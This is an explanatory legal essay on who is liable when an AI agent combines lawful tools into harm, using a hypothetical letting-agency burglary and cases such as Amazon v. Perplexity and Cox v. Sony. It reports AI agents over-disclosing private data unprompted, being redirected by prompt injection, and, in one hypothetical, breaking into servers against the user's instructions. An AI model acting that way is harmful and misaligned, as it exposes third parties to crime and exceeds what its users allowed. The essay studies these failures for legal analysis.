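# Liability for AI agent platforms when harmless tools combine into harm

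## What does it mean for harmless tools to combine into harm?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by choosing and using tools over several steps. A tool here is any program or service the agent can call, such as an address lookup, a calendar or a message sender. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and manage appointments, and one agent may use tools from many suppliers. Most of these tools are lawful and useful, but many are dual-use, meaning that they can also be used to cause harm. For example, a burglar could use the same address lookup that a plumber uses to find a customer's home.

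Courts have long had to decide whether makers of dual-use products, such as video recorders and file-sharing programs, are liable for what customers do with them. The rules from those cases mostly assume one product and one customer who misuses it. An AI agent, however, can combine several tools, each harmless in itself, and produce a harm that none of them could have caused alone. The victim then faces several companies, each of which can say that its own part worked properly. Which of them has to pay is mainly a question of tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which a victim can claim compensation, though copyright and patent law also offer some guidance.

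### How an agent puts tools together

Suppose a user tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to next week's conference. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) follows a request like this through its stages. The agent breaks the instruction into smaller goals, then repeatedly picks a tool, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. It may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking without asking anyone again. When a chatbot drafts an email, a person reads the draft and decides whether to send it, but an agent may carry out its intermediate steps without anyone looking at them.

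Many agents reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic first published in 2024. Its chapter *Tools* (2026) describes how this works. A tool provider runs a server that, on request, sends the agent's software a list of tools with each one's name, description and required input. The model selects a tool from the list, the agent's software calls it, and the result goes back to the model, which may then select another tool on another company's server. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The list can also change, so an agent may later have tools that its developer never tried.

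The protocol keeps no session, which matters for liability because a server cannot rely on the connection itself to relate one call to the next. The model carries any information that has to pass from one tool to another, so the combining happens inside the agent. The supplier of a message-sending tool therefore receives a recipient and a text, but ordinarily cannot see the calendar or address lookup from which the text came.

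Four kinds of company take part in such a system. The model developer trains the AI model that the agent runs on, and so shapes its general behaviour, including what it refuses to do. The agent developer builds the agent around that model, decides how it selects and connects tools, and adds checks such as requests for human approval. An agent developer that lets others add tools is usually called a platform. The tool provider supplies a tool and controls access to it. The deployer is the business that puts the agent to work for its own staff or customers. One company can fill several roles, as when a model developer sells its own assistant.

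IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, divides the chain in nearly the same way. The lawyers whose discussions it records thought that the model developer can do the most about the agent's underlying behaviour but knows the least about its eventual use, while companies further down the chain know more about the use but have less opportunity to change the behaviour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the European Union's AI Act, argues that a model developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once someone has put the model into a particular agent with a particular set of tools. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single actor fully understands how the whole system works.

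Often, no one chose the combination either. In ordinary software, a programmer decides that one component's output goes into another, and after an accident a court can find out who employed the programmer. An agent often makes that connection itself while it runs. Srinivasan observes in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that when one agent passes work to agents from other companies, "no human chose the specific combination" that carried out the task. The same is true of many combinations of tools. An agent with 20 tools can use three different ones in 6,840 sequences, and a developer is unlikely to test them all.

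Still, somebody chose the 20. IMDA records a view raised in discussions that an agent's degree of autonomy can itself be a design choice, for example when a company decides to give it a tool for navigating web browsers. So even if nobody chose the particular sequence, somebody may have chosen the range of sequences open to the agent. Much of the legal argument depends on whether a court looks at the sequence or the range.

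### The letting-agency case

In a hypothetical case, a letting agency, which rents out homes for their owners, gives its staff an assistant to help with viewings, repairs and inspections. The agency is the deployer, and it bought the assistant from an agent developer, which built it on another company's model. The assistant has three tools, each from a different supplier, and all of them work as advertised. A calendar reader returns appointments and notes, including the dates when tenants have said they will be away. An address lookup finds a tenant's address from their name. A message sender delivers texts and emails.

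The assistant uses all three tools and sends a message from which a burglar learns that the tenant's home will be empty for two weeks. He steals property worth $100,000. The police do not recover it and the burglar has no money, so the tenant seeks compensation from the companies. No single tool would have caused the loss. The calendar gives dates but no place, the lookup gives an address that is not secret, and the message sender has no information of its own to send.

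The story has three versions.

- In version A the user wanted this result. A member of the agency's staff is working with the burglar and uses the assistant to get him the address and the dates.
- In version B the user asked for something innocent, namely that the assistant ask some contractors for quotes on a boiler repair. The agent wrote to them, and added the full address and the fact that the tenant would be abroad until the 19th. One of the recipients made use of it.
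- In version C a stranger planted text where the agent would read it, and the text misled the agent into sending out the details. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user had asked for nothing of the kind and noticed nothing.

The tools and the loss are the same each time. The tenant has lost physical property, which tort law readily recognises as a loss, so the case does not depend on how a court would value privacy.

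### Evidence that harmful combinations occur

Version B has a close counterpart in laboratory tests. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six AI models on 1,000 synthetic cases in which the request was innocent, the tools were sound and nobody was attacking. On average, in 88.6 percent of cases, the models disclosed a sensitive conclusion that no single tool had revealed. In one example, a user asks for an expense report. The agent reads a restaurant charge, a lunch appointment, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor and a web search about non-compete clauses, and the report it sends to the user's manager suggests that the user is looking for another job. The models completed 98 percent of the tasks, so the leaks generally occurred in work that was otherwise successful. Leakage rose from 78.7 percent when the conclusion rested on two tools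 to 93.4 percent when it rested on five.

These figures do not measure how often such disclosures happen in real use, because Qiao and colleagues constructed every case so that the sensitive conclusion could be drawn. The experiment does show that the failure can occur without a malicious actor or a faulty component. It also persisted when the researchers told the models to share only what the task required, with leakage still at 69.8 percent under the most effective instruction. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), another test of how agents handle private data, points to components such as ticketing tools, shared notes and notification channels as the places where information escapes. The letting agency's message sender is one of these components.

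Separate controls on each tool would not have helped the tenant, since the assistant had permission to use all three. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares this to an old problem in database security, where a series of permitted queries can reveal a protected fact. The paper concludes that limits on access must cover whole workflows and the information derived from them.

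Deliberate combinations, as in version A, have occurred in the real world. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a state-sponsored operation against roughly 30 organisations that split its work into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

### The legal distinctions

Direct liability is liability for one's own wrongful act or defective product, while secondary liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. If the agent developer never tested whether its assistant reveals when tenants are away, a claim over the missing tests is one of direct liability. If the developer knew of the burglary plan and helped with it, the claim is secondary, because the burglar committed the main wrong. A victim can bring both claims over the same event.

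Some secondary liability depends on what the defendant knew and did. The main example is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly and substantially helping another to commit a wrong. Vicarious liability instead rests on a relationship or on control. The UNC School of Government's teaching handout *Vicarious Liability* (2014) includes the relationships between employer and employee, between business partners, and between a car's owner and its driver. In the usual case, according to Oxford University Press teaching material on English law, an employer who did nothing wrong may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed in the course of the job. This liability is secondary because the employee remains the primary wrongdoer, and in substance strict because the employer's own care makes no difference.

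An employer can also be at fault. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish vicarious liability from negligent hiring and negligent supervision, where the employer is liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the person who caused the harm. They apply the distinction to businesses that delegate work to AI agents.

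The second distinction is between fault and strict liability. Negligence, the ordinary form of fault, is a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not depend on fault, so a careful defendant can still lose. Product liability is the usual example, although it is not always clearly separate from fault. Gabison and Xian note that when the complaint concerns a product's design, US courts may ask whether a better design was available, which comes close to asking whether the maker took care.

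The two distinctions cut across each other:

| | Depends on fault | Does not depend on fault |
|---|---|---|
| Direct liability | Negligence: the agent developer failed to test for over-disclosure | Strict product liability: the assistant was defective, however careful its maker |
| Secondary liability | Aiding and abetting: a company knowingly helped the burglar | Vicarious liability: an employer answers for an employee's wrong |

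Readers of court decisions also need to know what stage a case had reached when the judge ruled. A US civil case begins with a complaint, which is the victim's account of events. Before the parties exchange evidence, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would plausibly amount to a legal wrong. A claim that survives has passed only this test. Unless the parties settle, the victim must still prove the facts and can lose on the evidence, at trial or on appeal. Several of the best-known rulings on AI come from this early stage, including the order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot companion. Yao uses that order but warns that such complaints and orders are not final findings of fact. A dismissal can be more informative, since it may mean that the law offers no remedy even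 if everything the victim alleges is true.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

Secondary liability requires an underlying wrong. In *Limelight v. Akamai* (2014), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated it as settled that liability for inducement, which means actively encouraging another to commit the wrong, "must be predicated on direct infringement". The same logic applies to other forms of secondary liability, so a court must identify a wrong before it can ask whether a company helped with it.

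Version A easily meets that condition because the staff member is a wrongdoer. The dispute is over how much the companies knew and contributed. Version C also has a wrongdoer, the stranger who planted the text, but the companies had never heard of him and would have stopped him if they could.

In version B the burglar committed a wrong, but a helper is ordinarily liable only if it knew of the wrong, and nobody involved with the assistant knew of a burglary. The failure on the companies' side was the disclosure, and there may be no human wrongdoer behind it. The user asked for repair quotes, the tool providers' services returned accurate results, and the AI agent composed the message. The agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so there is no employee's wrong to attribute to an employer through vicarious liability, unless a court is willing to treat the software as an employee.

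*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, describes what would follow if a court treated an AI system as the deployer's employee. Under the Restatement, an influential summary of US case law, an employer takes on the employee's entire share of responsibility. In the study's example, the AI system bears 15 percent of the fault, and adding that share to the deployer's brings the deployer to 55 percent. If the court instead treated the system as a product, strict product liability could, in some circumstances, also move the share to the deployer. If no company has to pay the system's 15 percent, the tenant goes without $15,000 in compensation.

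Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a case on the ground that the system acted autonomously. But removing this defence does not give the tenant a claim, and Yao points out that the statute leaves open how to divide responsibility among the parties.

The tenant's other option is direct liability, but fault may be hard to find there too, even if what happened inside the agent can be traced. IMDA's working group considered a hypothetical case in which an AI personal assistant broke into a cloud company's servers while its user slept, against her instructions. The browser tool "did not malfunction", because it did what the agent selected. The group accepted that the incident could have occurred even if every company in the chain had taken reasonable care.

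Version B is less favourable to the companies. A break-in by a booking assistant is a surprise, but an agent developer would struggle to call over-disclosure unforeseeable now that researchers have measured it across six models. A negligence claim is therefore plausible. The claimant would still have to identify what the particular company should have done differently, and each company will reply that the message was not its act.

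## When an agent acts, whose act is it in law?

If the agent developer argues that sending the message was not its act, a court has to address that argument before almost anything else, because the answer determines what kind of claim the tenant has. If the developer sent the message, any liability it has for the message is direct. If the letting agency sent it, the developer only supplied the means, and the tenant's claim against the developer must rest on secondary liability or on a separate complaint about the assistant's design.

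The law has no general rule for attributing an agent's acts to a person or company. Each law imposes liability for a particular kind of conduct, such as entering a computer, making a statement or turning down a job applicant, and courts ask who did it. The same click by an agent can therefore count as the user's act under one law and a company's under another.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most direct ruling so far came in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, over an AI shopping agent. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can look for goods on Amazon from inside the user's password-protected account. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow this, and objected again afterwards. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centred on Perplexity's decision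 not to send a "user-agent string" showing that an AI agent was at work, which would have let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and its Californian counterpart. To win under the federal Act it had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. So the case depended on who does the accessing, and that depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the sequence:

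1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers return instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser, still on the user's computer, sends the next request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers help choose the next click, but the user's computer sends it to Amazon. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's computers never contacted Amazon's directly.

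On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (an order that restrains a defendant while the case is still running) against Perplexity. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity, whatever Perplexity's customers had allowed. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended the order during the appeal.

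The appeal judges had trouble finding the right comparison. Perplexity likened the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari does not decide where to go next. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, holding that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, and held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They then applied *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court defined access as entry into a computer system or a part of one, and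 found that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry.

The definition of "whoever" that the court cited includes corporations, so it covers Perplexity as well as the shopper. Calling the Assistant a tool rules it out as the actor, but doesn't settle which of the other two was using it. The route of the traffic decided that question.

The court also read the Act narrowly because it is a criminal statute as well as a civil one, and under the rule of lenity judges resolve real ambiguity in such a statute against liability. If Perplexity was trespassing, its users might have committed a crime by helping. The California claim failed along with the federal one. California defines access more broadly, but liability under its statute still depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access.

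### Power Ventures and the limits of the ruling

Judge Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. During a promotion, it caused Facebook to send invitations to its users' friends, with the users' consent. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power switched to another. The court held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had said no. It compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe-deposit box but carries a shotgun into the bank. The bank may throw him out even though he has the key.

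On permission, Amazon's position looks much like Facebook's. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that the 2016 court concentrated on authorisation and assumed that Power had done the accessing. Power's own systems had also caused the messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The 2026 court also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a district judge had found no access by a browser extension that passively collected data already sent to the user. The Assistant is more active than that extension, but they share the feature that mattered, which is that the maker's servers do not contact the website.

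Many business agents lack that feature. If the letting agency's assistant runs on the agent developer's servers and calls the calendar, the lookup and the message sender from there, the developer's computers do contact the other systems, and the ruling protects the developer much less. The ruling also gives developers a reason to send such requests from users' machines.

The court limited its ruling, writing "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and expressly leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. The result might also change if the developer had more control over its agent. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court never reached whether Perplexity had authorisation. The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court was predicting who would win on an early record. Because the tenant's claim is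 in tort, the case is at most an analogy.

Civil liberties groups welcomed the ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose account of the technology the court had called the clearest, said that companies too often use the Act to bully the makers of helpful tools. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the district court's decision "shockingly poor" and thought the new precedent better. Eric Goldman, a law professor, was less comfortable with the ruling in comments added to McCarthy's post. He expects courts to examine closely how each developer helps its users, and to treat the developer as the actor once it crosses a threshold that is still unclear. That would make outcomes inconsistent and cases expensive to defend. He also cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which a ticket seller beat a software maker even though, as he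 understands the unclear facts, ticket brokers operated the software with some continuing help from its maker.

Goldman also worries about the users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon can pursue them, and the court confirms in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Attributing the access to shoppers instead of the company behind the agent therefore shifts the legal risk to people who are less able to judge it.

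On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may operate (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court that relies on contract law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal judges something that its own servers contradicted. The judges based their holding on a description of what those servers do, so the question of access could reopen if the allegation concerns that description and proves true.

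### Decisions that place the act with a company

Other claimants have succeeded in attributing an automated system's conduct to a company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

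Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded damages of about 650 Canadian dollars.

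*Moffatt* does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple and will appeal to judges elsewhere. When a business uses a system to speak to customers on its behalf, the system's statements are the business's own. The tribunal did not have to consider who had built the chatbot, because Moffatt had sued only the airline. The case therefore supports a claim against a deployer but offers little support for one against the companies that supplied the system.

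In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that many employers use to screen job applicants. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none. He alleges that the screening discriminates. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that the employers do the hiring.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, also of the federal district court in San Francisco, refused to dismiss Mobley's main claims against Workday. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday part of their traditional role, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. It made no difference to Lin that Workday used software rather than a person to do this. She distinguished Workday from the makers of ordinary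 spreadsheet and email programs, who take no part in deciding whom to hire.

The "agent" in that ruling is Workday the company, not its software, so Lin did not have to treat a program as a legal person. Her distinction is useful beyond employment because it separates a supplier whose product carries out a decision from one whose product helps make it. In the letting-agency case, the message sender looks like the email program, while the assistant, which chose what to tell the contractors, looks more like the screening software. But *Mobley* rests on statutes that mention agents, and ordinary tort law has no equivalent wording. The order also decided only that the claim could proceed.

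### Why agency law fits software badly

Agency law is the obvious place to look for a general answer, because it governs when one person's acts count as another's. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. The agent owes the principal loyalty and is personally liable for any tort it commits.

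An AI agent has little in common with an agent in the legal sense, since it cannot consent, owe loyalty or pay damages. Under a comment in the *Restatement*, a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other malfunctioning instrument.

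This works well enough when one person uses one program. With an AI agent, "the persons who use them" could mean the staff member who typed the request, the letting agency that pays for the assistant, or the agent developer that runs it on its servers. The *Restatement* does not specify which, and the Ninth Circuit had to rely instead on the route the traffic took.

Employer liability requires an employee who can commit a tort, and that employee must also have acted within the scope of the job. An act falls outside that scope if the employee was pursuing a course of conduct that served no purpose of the employer's. This test presupposes someone who can have a purpose. A court could instead ask whether the software was carrying out a task the business had given it, which would be a sensible adaptation but also new law.

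Even then, the court would have to decide who the employer is. Courts face a similar problem when one firm lends a worker to another, such as a crane operator who comes with a hired crane. Under the *Restatement*, the answer depends on which firm had the right to control the worker's conduct and was better placed to prevent the injury. For the assistant, the answer could vary with the mistake. The agency decides what jobs to give it and which calendar it may read, while the developer decides whether it checks a message for private details before sending it.

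Apparent authority is less demanding. A business is bound by what someone does in its name if an outsider reasonably believed, because of something the business said or did, that the business had authorised it. A customer who relies on a company's chatbot is in much the same position, which may be why *Moffatt* seems such an easy case. In the letting-agency case, a contractor who accepted a repair job from the assistant could use the same argument. The tenant could not, because he never dealt with the assistant or relied on anything it wrote.

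### What California's AB 316 removes

California's AB 316, a state statute, might settle the matter. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system acted autonomously, so an airline there could not defend itself by calling its chatbot a separate entity.

The statute preserves every other defence, so a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of anyone else. The barred argument is hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. The agent developer may not argue that the assistant decided by itself to include the dates, but it may apparently use much the same logs to argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen that a request for boiler quotes would lead to this result. Judges will have to decide when the second argument merely restates the first.

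AB 316 also does not determine which of several companies is liable. The model developer and the agent developer both developed the AI, and the letting agency used it, so none of the three can defend itself by blaming the assistant, though each can still blame the other two. The suppliers of the calendar reader and the address lookup may fall outside the statute if their services contain no AI, in which case they could presumably still blame the assistant.

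### Whose act was the message?

In version A, the staff member wanted the burglar to have the information and used the assistant to send it. Under the reasoning in *Perplexity* and ordinary principles, the act is his because he chose the result and the software carried it out. Whether it is also the agency's act depends on employer liability. Helping a burglar serves no purpose of a letting agency, so the agency would probably not be liable under the *Restatement* test. Californian courts ask more broadly whether the risk is typical of the business, and a tenant could argue that misuse of keys and absence dates is a typical risk of a letting agency. The developers and tool providers did not send the message, so any claim that they share responsibility for the staff member's wrong must rest on secondary liability.

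Deciding whose act it was is fairly easy even in Version B, which looks like the harder case. The message went to contractors on the agency's business, in response to an employee's request. If the law treats the employee as the sender, he was doing his job and the agency is responsible for what he did. If the assistant is merely the agency's instrument, the agency sent the message itself. Either way, responsibility for the act falls on the agency as deployer, although the tenant must still show that sending the message was careless.

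The message may also have been the agent developer's act, but this is much less certain. The tenant would cite *Mobley*, since the agency had in effect delegated the choice of what to disclose. If the assistant ran on the developer's servers, the tenant would point that out too. The developer would answer that it had never heard of this tenant and was not acting for the agency in any sense that tort law recognises. Under current law the developer has the stronger argument, so claims against developers tend to focus on the design. The model developer is even further removed from the message, and the tool providers only returned data or passed on text that others had written.

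In version C, the stranger is the one who intended the disclosure. Criminal law has long treated a person who tricks an innocent messenger into delivering poison as the poisoner, and a court could treat a person who plants text the same way. The agency could still face a claim because its system sent the message, but the complaint against it and every other company in the chain is that they failed to keep the stranger out. AB 316 allows each of them to argue that the stranger was at fault.

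## When is the maker of a dual-use tool liable for users' copyright infringement?

When a user commits the wrongful act, the victim may still want to sue the company that supplied the tool. American courts have faced such claims most often in copyright law. For more than a century, film studios, publishers and record labels have sued the makers of tools that others used for copying, because one supplier is easier to find than thousands of infringers and usually has more money.

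The US Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so judges developed the rules. Contributory infringement depends on what the supplier did, knew and intended. Vicarious liability depends on whether the supplier controlled the infringing activity and profited from it. In March 2026 the Supreme Court sharply narrowed contributory infringement, and AI companies were citing the decision within weeks.

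### From silent film to file-sharing

The Supreme Court's first case on contributory infringement, *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), concerned a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) recounts that the Kalem Company had a writer read the novel and describe certain scenes, filmed actors performing them, and sold the film to dealers, through whom it reached theatres. The courts treated the public showings as the infringement, so the theatres were the direct infringers. Kalem argued that it had only sold film, which a buyer could also watch privately without infringing.

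The justices agreed that a seller, such as a liquor dealer, does not become an accomplice merely by supposing, or even knowing, that a buyer has something unlawful in mind. But Kalem was liable because it had advertised its film for the infringing use, which was also the film's most obvious use.

In *Gershwin v. Columbia Artists Management* (1971), the federal appeals court in New York broadened the rule, and other appeals courts adopted its version. Under this test, anyone who knows of infringing activity and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is a contributory infringer. The test therefore covered suppliers that materially contributed to infringement but, unlike Kalem, did not encourage it.

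In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Universal and Disney had sued over Sony's Betamax, a home video recorder that viewers used to tape television programmes without permission. Sony could expect some buyers to infringe, but it had no dealings with them after the sale and no way of knowing which ones did. The majority borrowed its rule from patent law, where it protects sellers of ordinary goods.

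Under that wording, lawful use does not have to be the main use. The Court found that some programme owners were happy for viewers to tape their shows. The big sports leagues did not object, and the children's presenter Fred Rogers testified that he liked the idea of families taping his show to watch together later. The Court also held that taping a programme to watch later was fair use, which needs no permission.

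Napster was easier to sue because it was a service in continuing contact with its users. The songs stayed on users' computers, but Napster kept a central index of file names and its software arranged the transfers. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that Napster could be liable if it learned of specific infringing files, knew or should have known that they were available on its system, and failed to act. It could also be vicariously liable for failing to patrol an index it could search. Napster could not comply with the resulting injunction and shut down.

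Two successors to Napster, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed file-sharing software with no central index and did not control what users did with it after downloading it. The Ninth Circuit held that *Sony* protected them because the software had lawful uses, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 2005. It said *Sony* only stops courts from presuming bad intent from the design or sale of a product with substantial lawful uses. A company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for inducement if other evidence proves that object. Both companies had courted Napster's former users, neither had tried to develop a filter, and their advertising income rose with use of the software. The lack of a filter would not have been enough to make them liable without other evidence of intent.

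Lower courts also kept the older test of knowledge plus material contribution and adapted it to online services. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the operator of a computer system could be liable if it actually knew that specific infringing material was available on its system, could take "simple measures" to prevent further damage, and continued to provide access anyway. Agent developers would have had good reason to worry about that rule, since their logs may record which text an agent copied and for whom.

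### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other music companies hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to trace illegal file-sharing to particular internet connections, and it sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. Cox warned subscribers, then suspended them, and could terminate their service after 13 notices. In that period it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. The music companies cited messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and put subscription revenue first.

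A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or just under $100,000 a work. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, rejected the vicarious claim, set aside the award, and ordered a new trial on damages. But it upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing.

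On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed, so there was nothing left to retry on the contributory claim. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and seven joined the majority opinion, which Justice Clarence Thomas wrote. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and a copyright owner can prove that intention in only two ways:

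- The provider induced the infringement through specific acts of encouragement, as Grokster had.
- The provider supplied a service tailored to infringement, meaning one that is not capable of "substantial" or "commercially significant" lawful uses.

Knowing about infringement does not satisfy either requirement, even if the provider fails to act. Cox had discouraged infringement, though weakly, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. On this view, the number of notices Cox had received and its failure to cut off more subscribers hardly mattered. Twelve days later, the Court vacated a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas internet provider and told the appeals court to reconsider, according to JD Supra's *ISPs Off the Hook*.

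### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited secondary liability "without any meaningful explanation". The justices in *Grokster* had expressly left room for other fault-based rules from the common law, the law that judges develop case by case, in a passage the majority did not mention. Sotomayor would have considered one of those rules, aiding and abetting.

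The majority reasoned that Congress usually creates secondary liability in express words, as it had for patents, where the statute contains close equivalents of the two routes. The Court was therefore "loath to expand" copyright liability beyond its own precedents. That argument is weaker against a theory that appeals courts had used for half a century than it would be against a new one. Ochoa adds that the majority took its account of the two routes from a concurring opinion in *Grokster* that represented the views of only three justices and did not suggest that these were the only routes.

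Sotomayor also objected that a provider could now sell a connection to a customer who says a competitor cut him off after years of piracy, without becoming liable for his infringement. She thought the decision left internet providers with no use for the safe harbour Congress created for those that act against repeat infringers.

*Getting Online Copyright Right*, an article published by the George Washington Law Review, defends the decision. It argues that the theories lower courts had used against internet providers never had a coherent basis and conflated the safe harbour's conditions with the common law. The decision also gives companies an easier rule to follow, as even Ochoa concedes.

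Sotomayor's own reason for excusing Cox was that it could not tell who was infringing. A notice identified only an internet connection, which might serve a family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password or the thousands of customers of a smaller provider. She therefore thought it unreasonable to infer that Cox meant to help the infringers.

### Vicarious liability after Cox

Vicarious copyright liability requires that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. The doctrine grew out of employers' liability for their employees' acts and is traditionally just as strict, but it no longer requires an employment relationship.

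Cox escaped this claim because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that Cox would have earned the same if all of them had stopped infringing. The music companies showed that file-sharing made up 13 percent of Cox's traffic, and that subscribers with 20 or more notices paid higher fees because they used more data. The court answered that people also buy fast connections for lawful streaming and video games. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the case, which left the doctrine unchanged.

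Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely more on vicarious liability from now on. He notes that most courts treat the power to terminate a user's access as sufficient control, which would leave proving financial benefit as the main obstacle. An agent developer that charges for each task is more exposed on that point than an internet provider that charges a flat fee.

### Concord v. Anthropic

The two rulings in *Concord v. Anthropic* show how the older rules applied to an AI company. Eight music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that its Claude models reproduced their song lyrics when users asked for them. In March 2025 the federal district court in San Jose dismissed the contributory and vicarious infringement claims because the publishers had not shown that any third party had infringed. The complaint referred only to unidentified users who "might" ask for lyrics, according to the law firm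 Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*. At the hearing the publishers appeared to acknowledge that they or their investigators had written at least some of the prompts. The judge did not decide whether an investigator's prompt could count as third-party infringement, but secondary liability requires actual infringement, and a product's capacity to infringe on request does not meet that requirement.

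The publishers amended their complaint, and in October 2025 Judge Eumi Lee let both claims proceed. Anthropic had built guardrails that examined prompts and answers to limit infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge found it plausible that Anthropic had learned from these guardrails that specific users were obtaining lyrics. She also found a plausible financial benefit, because Anthropic allegedly earned money each time a user requested lyrics and again each time Claude produced them, and the availability of lyrics might draw users to Claude.

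Before *Cox*, developers were in an awkward position, because looking for infringement created evidence that they knew about it. *Cox* largely removes this problem for contributory claims, since knowledge is no longer enough for liability and efforts to discourage infringement count in the provider's favour.

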